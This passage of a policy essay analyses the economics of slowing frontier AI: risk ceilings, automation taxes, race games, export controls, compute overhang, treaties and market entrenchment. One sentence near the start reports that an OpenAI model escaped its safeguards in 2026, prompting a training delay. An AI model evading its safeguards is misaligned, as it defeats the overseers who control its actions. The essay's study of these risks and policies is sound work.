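The result would fail if companies were too cautious, for example because most of the benefits of their research went to others, since a cap can't make them go faster. The model also has only one company, so no rival can overtake it while it waits. If people learned nothing by waiting and gained no time to reduce the harm, learning by use would be the only reason left for going gradually.

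Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be. They think the 2023 request for a pause now looks premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They made that judgment, which concerns only one past cap, in June 2026, before OpenAI delayed training after one of its models escaped its safeguards. Their theorem would support a strict limit or a very loose one, depending on the evidence. It is more useful for choosing the form of a legal speed limit, such as the one Amodei wants, than for setting its level.

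### A ceiling on danger with a deadline

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model, society learns over time whether a technology is dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a case where the technology can also become safer over time. A company divides its growing supply of compute among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. The regulator promises that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling and that no advance will come more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. It must make both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

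The danger at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and speed is how fast F is rising. The first term, h(F), is the danger from running a model that capable. The second term is the danger from each step to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard. Slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models and leaves the danger from the steps unchanged, so it helps only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge.

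The ceiling therefore implies a minimum learning time:

T ≥ ln(h₁/c) / (a × m)

Here h₁ is the hazard from operating the final model without protection, c is the ceiling, and m is the fastest rate at which safety knowledge can grow if research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The unknown a is the ratio of research's true productivity to its assumed productivity. In the scenario, h₁ is 57 times c, and the minimum time is 17.2 months when a is 1. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives the company 30 months. If a is below 0.57, no rule can satisfy both promises.

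Under the proposed rule, the company puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development path at the original speed. Because its compute quadruples in a year, development after a full year's wait takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest can go to more safety work or to customers.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it guarantee both promises? | Loss of customer services over five years |
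|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | None would be enough |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes, with a year of learning and all spare compute on safety | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 4.1% |

Each of the two workable plans leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at the productivity shown in its row, compared with 75% at full speed in the scenario. The five-year figures don't show the long gap in service. Customers get nothing for 30 months under the stricter plan, and under the cheaper one they lose about half the value of their services over the first two years.

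Learning early works best because the knowledge protects every later model, and the current model is still fairly safe. The value of a short extra pause is the knowledge gained per month times the danger still ahead, minus the danger of waiting with the current model. At the usual level of safety research, this value falls as development proceeds and turns negative at about month 16 of 18. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date. When research becomes three times as productive and half the old knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month nine. The later start lowers the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 30% to 27%.

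If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. In that case, requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, which would slow development by a year, raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do AI research with much older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes when the models are most dangerous. A pause at the very start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more compute and spends less time with each dangerous model. This benefit would shrink or reverse if rapid catching-up were itself especially dangerous.

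The numbers, including the 75% risk, are judgments taken from Lifland and colleagues' worked example. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 do not depend on the 75% figure if the ceiling changes in proportion to the risk, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The model also assumes that the company obeys and that its supply of compute keeps growing. A regulator can set the dates by fixing shares of compute, but the risk will then vary. Fixing the risk with a ceiling can cause very long delays, such as 25 months at half the assumed productivity.

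### Slower automation for displaced workers

Another argument for going slowly doesn't depend on catastrophe. Suppose automation halves a clerk's pay, but he expects to earn more again after retraining. If he can't borrow to spread the loss over many years, he has to cut his spending now, when each dollar matters most to him.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms automate too fast in these conditions. Firms use the market interest rate to weigh this year's profits against later ones, and ignore how badly displaced workers need money in the early years. Slower automation raises the workers' income in those years. A tax that slows automation can therefore make the economy more efficient, even if the government has no interest in reducing inequality.

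They test the idea in a model fitted to the United States from 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 years with the best tax on automation investment. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% or 7% after a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of a 0.80% increase in their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is a modest 0.20%.

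Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, derive a formula for a temporary tax on automation. The part that comes from displaced workers is

tax = (W/M) × (v − 1) × e

W is the total pay of workers still in the affected jobs, and M is spending on the new technology. An extra dollar is worth v times as much to these workers as to the average person, and a 1% increase in automation lowers their wages by e%. If W equals M, v is 1.2 and e is 0.4, then this part of the tax is 8%. As workers leave for other jobs, W shrinks and the tax should fade.

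Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers left routine work each year, so half would still be there after 26 years. The best tax was 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the version that ended soonest. It would have turned a welfare loss of 1–3% for displaced workers into a gain of up to 1%. They also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs rapidly in 1990. Workers there moved at about 3% a year, and only a rate of about 20% would have justified such fast cuts.

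But Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing the technology itself. A 1% tax on automation deters only firms that would save less than 1% by automating, so society loses little, and the tax on other firms raises revenue. If the technology becomes 1% less productive, every firm using it loses the full 1%, and nobody collects any revenue. Once the best tax is in place, faster technical progress always raises welfare in their model. This seriously weakens the case for pausing frontier training to protect displaced workers. A government worried about those workers should prefer to slow the use of AI that replaces them, while letting the models improve.

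### Paying the workers instead

Both pairs of economists would prefer that the government compensate displaced workers rather than slow automation, if it could find them cheaply and pay them enough. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best tax on automation is zero when these payments are perfectly targeted. The workers keep their income, and everyone else gets the benefits sooner.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a worker lost a job to technology or for some other reason. The United States has tried something similar for trade with its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which offers retraining, longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance to workers who lose their jobs to imports. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income lost. A more generous safety net for everyone avoids having to identify who lost work to technology,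 but it weakens the incentive to work, so Lehr and Restrepo recommend combining it with a temporary tax.

Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a government would have to give the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000 to match the benefit of their tax on automation. Across the workforce, this would cost far more than the existing trade programme. The money would go to workers, so the high budget cost does not make the payments wasteful. Slowing automation also has a burden, part of which falls on other workers and new generations and does not appear in any budget. The better argument for the tax is that governments have rarely managed to get such payments to the right people.

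### How far the evidence on jobs applies to AI

These estimates rely on evidence from earlier machines and software. Lehr and Restrepo draw on a study of Americans who had routine jobs in 1985. By 2007 their wages had fallen 16% relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. Another study they use found that the average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese imports lost half a year's pay between 1992 and 2007. These findings support the premise that displaced workers can suffer for a long time, but they don't show that AI is having the same effect.

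National figures on jobs and pay in 2026 cannot show this alone either. Labour's share of income would fall if AI replaced workers, but also if chip makers and AI companies became much more profitable without anyone losing a job. Average wages could rise while a smaller group of displaced workers became much poorer. To attribute losses to AI, researchers have to compare people in exposed jobs with similar people in other work, and allow for interest rates, trade and earlier hiring booms. They also have to follow the same people long enough to see whether they recover. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so nobody can yet have a record like the one for routine workers.

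AI could strengthen or weaken the case for gradual automation. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing down when the pay of workers whose jobs were automated fell behind faster than it did in the past. But both models assume that displaced workers can eventually move to jobs that the technology has made better paid. If AI could do nearly all jobs, a slower pace would preserve wages for longer, but workers would still have no jobs to move to and would need a lasting source of income other than their labour.

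## What happens when only some developers slow down

AI developers have rivals, and one that slows down alone may only let another win.

### The race as a payoff table

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner. If both go slowly, each is equally likely to win, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If only one races, it wins nine times out of ten, but the risk rises to 30%. If both race, the odds are even again and the risk is 40%. Multiplying the prize by the chance of winning it and the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these payoffs, with A's first:

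| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| **A races** | 63, 7 | 30, 30 |

Developers A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 30, although they could have had 45 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that the AI race has this structure as a central tenet of the case for racing, and disputes it.

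With other numbers, the developers' incentives change. If racing alone carried a 60% risk and racing together 70%, a lone racer could expect only 36, so A would go slowly if it trusted B to do the same. If A expected B to race, it would still race too, because racing would be worth 15 to it and going slowly only 4. Even at the original risks, the temptation to race alone disappears if the winner shares enough of the benefits to leave the loser with 60. Going slowly together is then worth 72 to each developer, and racing alone is worth 67. In both cases the problem is a lack of trust, which inspections could ease. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the usual reading of the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

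A higher risk of catastrophe does not discourage a developer from racing if the developer can't change that risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares racing with going slowly. If developer B is sure to race and the chance of catastrophe is 90% whatever developer A does, A's payoff is 1 for going slowly and 5 for racing.

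Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful, because their two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily. At low risk the firms race, and at high risk only pacing is stable, since a leader can reduce the danger by stopping. In between, they may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. For two firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold, pacing forever is worth more than racing forever when

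yearly hazard > (1 − g) × growth

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress, and growth is how fast profits rise when both firms race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and g is one half, pacing is better for the two firms together when racing carries a hazard above 10% a year. Either firm may still want to break away at that level, especially if it can hide new capabilities until it releases them.

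### Numbers, information and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of teams that compete by skimping on safety. Each team has a random skill between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

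When nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. The other two columns below come from similar calculations. In every row µ is 1, so skill varies between teams by as much as safety can.

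| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually does too, but it can raise the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners. For example, if µ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

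Transparency between rivals is more useful when there is some restraint to enforce. This is why the result about information seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who want rivals to see each other's progress. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Where firms can respond, seeing each other's progress helps them catch a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly.

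*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It assumes that being first to AGI is extremely valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

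They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This cutoff complicates the case for capping compute. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A cap could then increase the danger. The cutoff depends on how much firms value winning and how likely they think catastrophe is, so it is hard to tell whether today's industry is above or below it.

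### How rivals respond to one company's restraint

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. That would support Amodei's plan to bind Anthropic first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker effect. Gan models three companies that each spend half their compute on building stronger models and together run a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from Lifland and colleagues' scenario.

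If one lab almost stops, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three adopted the same limit, the risk would be 6%, though development would take 69 months instead of 18. One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as a shared limit would. If the shared limit could delay development by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%.

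Rivals can respond to one lab's slowdown by speeding up. In this model, when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what every surviving lab keeps. That threshold is three times with three labs and fifteen times with five, so one lab's restraint is less likely to spread when more labs are competing.

Requiring more safety work reduces risk less when labs' speed isn't limited. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs took compute from customers and raced harder, devoting 75% of their compute to research. The risk still fell to 54%, but with the same safety share and a common speed limit, it fell to 4%.

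### Would another country take the lead?

The same problem arises between countries, where no government can impose a common rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide halt, but estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

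A follower may need longer than its current lag suggests, because it learns a great deal from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the follower's progress as

follower's speed = own research + 0.11 × (leader's level − follower's level)

with speed measured per month. The second term covers ideas that spread from the leader, and it shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. In his example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. A follower with as much compute as the leader, also six months behind, would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they suggest that the United States could afford a pause of several months and not one of several years.

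The timing of a slowdown also matters. The rules proposed by Lifland and colleagues include a monthly ceiling on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research. In Gan's example, these two rules reduce the leader's own danger but raise the danger to the world, because they delay the leader late in development, when AI is very capable and a follower that keeps racing can catch up. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly over time.

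Gan's follower races whatever the leader does. *Against racing to AGI* argues the opposite, that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, some of China's speed is a response to American speed, and restraint could slow both countries. The objection that slowing down hands over the lead is still strong against a long pause by one country, because a government that misjudged its rival could lose its lead before it found out.

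### Export controls as a slowdown for rivals

The United States has been slowing its rivals since October 2022 through a series of controls on sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies still produced competitive models at much lower cost. One way round the controls was to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that route. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more compute than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many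 sales to American-headquartered companies there.

Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, where it loses all overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5, and one source feared that the new rule would push the release into 2027.

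The rule was too recent to explain why Z.AI was already late. The source attributed part of the delay to OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). This gives some support to Gan's assumption that followers learn a great deal from the leader. The controls may also encourage developers to use compute more efficiently. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The company says it can match models with two to three trillion.

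American AI companies are the most likely to benefit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) predicts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will have more time to keep professional customers, though it is too early for sales figures to show this. American-headquartered data-centre companies gain from their exemption in the five countries. American firms that rent chips may also gain from lower prices, though the one price change reported so far could have other causes. The Business Times reported that the index price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip for an hour fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

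The losers include Chinese developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes them as under pressure from both Washington and their American competitors. Asian data-centre owners lose tenants, and customers who wanted cheaper Chinese models have to wait.

It is less clear that the controls have made anyone safer. The US Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule justified it on national security grounds (BIS, 2026). The controls slow the followers without slowing the frontier. In Gan's model, a weaker follower takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to pause. The leader could equally use that time to get further ahead, in which case the controls have mainly protected its business.

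### The overhang argument

Opponents of a pause also argue that it would only store up progress for later. The argument goes like this:

1. A rule stops the largest training runs, but factories go on making chips and companies go on buying them to serve customers.
2. Researchers keep finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.
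3. Investors keep the money they would have spent on training, and can put it into a larger run later.
4. The pause ends, and every developer can use all of this at once.
5. Capabilities that would have arrived over years arrive within months, which leaves little time to notice problems.

Gan's assumptions make it possible to estimate the size of the jump. Compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Development from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists takes 18 months without a pause. If the pause comes at the start and the chips keep accumulating, the results are:

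| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Development time after restart | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays powerful AI by only about five months, and a five-year pause is followed by very rapid progress. Even so, powerful AI never arrives earlier than it would have without the pause, and safety researchers can work throughout it. It is also doubtful that the number of chips would grow so quickly for five years, because companies that couldn't sell better models would have less reason to buy a thousand times as many.

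If limits on chips kept the stock fixed during the pause, and the stock then grew as before, development would take the full 18 months after the restart, so a year's pause would delay it by a year. A government could also avoid the sprint after the restart by lifting the limit on training gradually, if it could still enforce one. The overhang argument is strongest against a short pause that ends on a fixed date with no limits on chips, which is roughly what the 2023 letter requested.

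Growing stocks of chips also weaken agreements between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes two countries that agree to stop developing stronger models. Each must be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to match the leader's best model if it cheated, but after two years of growth in compute, it would need only 5.7 months. As that time shrinks, each country has to monitor the other more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

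In Gan's example, an agreement between the two countries stops being possible after 18.9 months. That limit rises to 25.5 months if both countries also carry out matching safety research that the other can verify, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. These dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, but the mechanism gives negotiators a good reason to limit chips as well as training.

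### Two agreements meant to bind everyone

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, instead proposes slowing development and delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reported the proposal in July 2026, and Gan describes its checks and dates under the name Plan A.

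| | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Development | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² | A US-China deal in 2029, a pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and a restart in 2040 |
| Chips | Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility | Each side declares its compute; inspectors count chips and audit data centres |
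| Training | Inspectors check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods | Only in audited data centres |
| Research | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the checks | Continues openly, with companies disclosing everything except the model weights |
| End | When methods for controlling superintelligence have worked for years | On a planned date |

The treaty's training limit is very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the permitted computation. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model with that much computation.

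Finding the chips would be a large task. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because tools for checking chips remotely are at an early stage. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could take stronger measures to disrupt a project close to superintelligence.

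Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, cost industry and financial markets money, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The AI Futures Project's plan would give up fewer of AI's benefits, because development would continue for years under supervision. But its openness has a drawback, because Chinese companies can catch up faster if American companies disclose their methods. In Gan's model, a smaller gap between countries leaves less time to respond to cheating. The plan's five-year pause is also far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example.

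An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough for a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years. They wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that his audience would probably not listen. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore recommends steps that don't yet restrict AI, such as tracking chips, keeping their supply chain concentrated, and having the two countries tell each other where their major data centres are.

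### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could still sell access to existing models, and narrow systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold would be exempt. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

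How much surveillance a pause would need depends on what it bans. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. A government could monitor the data centres that hold them without monitoring ordinary people. The treaty also covers much smaller clusters, down to 16 H100 chips, which cost only about $500,000 in 2025. A university or a small company could own that many.

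Better algorithms would push the limit lower still. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, after three years a single H100 could do work that takes 27 today. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would instead ban research that leads to better algorithms, but this would require monitoring researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check that none of them was breaking the ban.

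Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the current path is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be giving up privacy to prevent a distant danger. Shared control between countries and narrow legal powers would reduce the risk of abuse, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that others could misuse verification tools.

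Hodak's objection is much stronger against a halt lasting decades than against a pause of a year or two on the largest training runs. In a year or two, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of three to nine, so a run that now needs thousands of chips would still need hundreds.

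## How a slowdown would change competition, prices and quality in theory

Critics fear that a slowdown every company obeyed would entrench the market leader, making it harder for trailing companies or public alternatives to challenge the leader's position.

A company with the best model can charge a lot for whatever only that model can do. Normally this advantage soon shrinks, because rivals learn to do the same things for less and the leader has to cut its price or build something better. A slowdown delays the next model, so the leader can keep charging for the current one with less risk that a rival will overtake it. Meanwhile, its customers build their software and habits around its product, and its lobbyists help to shape the rules. When the slowdown ends, the leader has more money, more customers and regulations that suit it. A temporary lead could then become lasting private control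 of a service that much of the economy needs.

### Who fears entrenchment

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the big AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". They are still open to safety talks between the companies and propose their own way to structure them.

The blogger Tursor (2026), in *[A Necessary Abomination] Freeze the Board* accepts that the safety fears may be justified, but is suspicious that the leading companies want a slowdown just as other ways of building valuable AI are catching up. He writes that small models now beat frontier models at some specialised work, and that governments are building their own AI infrastructure to avoid depending on American companies. These examples partly undercut his argument, because a limit on the largest training runs would leave small specialised models free to improve.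 It would shield the leaders from those models only if the rules covered small models too.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has attacked the view that only "an extreme concentration of power" can keep people safe from AI (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). A month later, he argued against an industry-wide slowdown, saying that competition and market forces would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). That is plausible for harms to the customer, such as deleted files, but less so for harms to other people, because a buyer has much less reason to avoid a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital.

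Most of the people arguing over a slowdown have something to gain. Meta trails the leading companies, which would like to stay ahead. But a company's motives for seeking a slowdown don't determine whether it is right about the danger or whether it would end up with a monopoly. The effects depend on how the slowdown works.

### A worked example

Suppose that each unit of quality is worth $1 to a buyer and that any company spends $2 to serve one. The leader's model has a quality of 10 and the follower's has 8. If the follower sells at cost, the buyer gains 8 − 2 = $6. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge $4, which also leaves the buyer with $6. In general, while the follower stays in the market:

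price = cost + (leader's quality − follower's quality)

buyer's gain = follower's quality − cost

The leader's quality doesn't appear in the second formula. When the leader improves alone, it can charge for the whole improvement, and buyers benefit only once the follower catches up.

| What happens | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | $4 | $6 |
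| Only the leader stops, and the follower catches up | 10 | 10 | $2 | $8 |
| Both stop where they are | 10 | 8 | $4 | $6 |
| Both advance by 4 | 14 | 12 | $4 | $10 |
| Only the follower stops, and the leader advances by 4 | 14 | 8 | $8 | $6 |
| The rules shut the follower out | 10 | None | $10 | $0 |

The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on which companies it restricts. Stopping only the leader helps buyers in the short run, while shutting out the follower hurts them badly. Stopping both companies doesn't raise the price, but buyers lose the $4 they would have gained from better models, so they can lose from a slowdown even when prices are stable.

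The example also gives mixed evidence about Anthropic's motives. A leader that stops alone, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next model, risks losing its whole $2 profit margin. But Anthropic also wants the government to restrict its rivals, which would protect that margin.

### Speed limits and ceilings

Two rules that treat every company alike can have opposite effects on competition. A rule that slows every company in the same proportion keeps the follower behind, but a ceiling at the level of the leader's current model lets the follower catch up, and the price falls to $2. The 2023 open letter proposed a six-month ceiling at the level of GPT-4, so companies with weaker models could have used that time to catch up.

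A ceiling below the leader's current model is much worse for competition if the leader can keep selling that model. With a ceiling of 9, the follower would have to stop there, and the leader could charge $3 indefinitely. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has this problem, because it would leave existing models in use but set its training limit well below them. Whoever owned the best models when it took effect would keep that advantage, possibly for decades. Open-weight models already public would be the main limit on what those owners could charge.

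A milder slowdown can narrow the gap between the leader and the follower without stopping either. Suppose the leader normally improves by 4 units a year and the follower reaches each level six months later, so the gap is 2. If the leader slows to 2 units a year and the follower stays six months behind, the gap shrinks to 1. After a year the leader is at 12 and the follower at 11, so the price is $3 and the buyer gains $9. At full speed the leader would have reached 14 and the buyer would have gained $10, so the slowdown makes the best model 2 units worse but costs the buyer only $1. The gap narrows this way only if followers remain free to train models up to the frontier.

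### Compliance costs, chips and switching

Safety rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose tastes differ enough for the follower to keep 2 million customers while the leader has 20 million, and new rules cost each company $20 million a year. That is $1 per customer for the leader and $10 for the follower. Even if its customers paid the full $8 that its model is worth to them, the follower would earn only $12 million after the cost of serving them, so it would have to close. The leader could then raise its price from $4 to $10. Its yearly margin on its existing customers would rise by $120 million, from $40 million to $160 million, while the rules would cost it only $20 million.

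Startup investors often raise this objection to AI regulation. The venture capital firm a16z argues in *Who Regulates AI* that burdensome compliance makes it harder for startups to keep pace with larger companies. It objects more to rules on how companies build models than to rules against harmful uses. The firm has money at stake, but its argument holds for any large fixed cost, because such a cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. A rule whose cost rose with company size, or that exempted small companies, would hurt startups much less.

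In testimony to Congress, Chilson (2025) urged lawmakers to remove old regulatory barriers and avoid adding new ones. He also expects better AI tools to help small teams compete with larger rivals in industries outside AI, such as creative content. If he is right, a slowdown could weaken competition in those industries by making small firms wait for the tools. They could still use the models already on sale, so the loss would depend on how much better the next ones would have been.

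Access to chips could also decide who benefits. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic came to depend on cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon for compute. A limit on buying new chips would strengthen the companies that already owned them, and newcomers would have to rent from those companies. A limit on the largest training runs might instead leave the leaders with spare chips, which would help newcomers if the chips' owners were willing to rent them to competitors.

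The example also assumed that switching suppliers is free. If switching costs a customer $1, because her staff know the old product and it stores her records, the leader can charge $5 instead of $4. A long freeze could raise that cost as she stored more records and built more software around the product. If it reached $3, the leader could charge $7, and the buyer would gain $3 instead of the $6 she gained when switching was free, even though neither model had changed. A follower can normally overcome switching costs by releasing a much better model, but a freeze prevents that. A rule that let customers take their records and settings with them would reduce these costs.

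Better chips and more efficient software could lower prices during a slowdown by making existing models cheaper to run. If the cost of serving a customer fell from $2 to $1 for both companies, the price would fall to $3 and the buyer would gain $7. But if the leader had no competitor, the price would stay at $10 and the leader would keep the extra dollar.

Companies would also save money by training fewer models. Competition ties prices to the cost of serving a customer, so these savings would go to shareholders at first. Where the rules allow, customers could benefit indirectly if companies used the chips freed from training to serve more people, or if the higher profits attracted new competitors.

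### Would AI become a monopoly without a slowdown?

The AI market may move towards fewer competitors even without a slowdown, so the effects of a slowdown should be compared with that path rather than with today's market. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that the AI industry "seems poised to become less competitive over time". It attributes this to the economics of AI development, the supply chain and the belief that bigger models are better. A slowdown that stopped the largest training runs from growing might therefore help some competitors, because they would not have to raise ever more money to stay near the frontier.

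Some legal scholars go further and suspect that AI is a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the total cost of producing a quantity Q. Two railway companies connecting the same towns would have to build the track twice. AI looks similar because a frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to ask a question. Customers may also supply data that improves the model, which brings in more customers and still more data.

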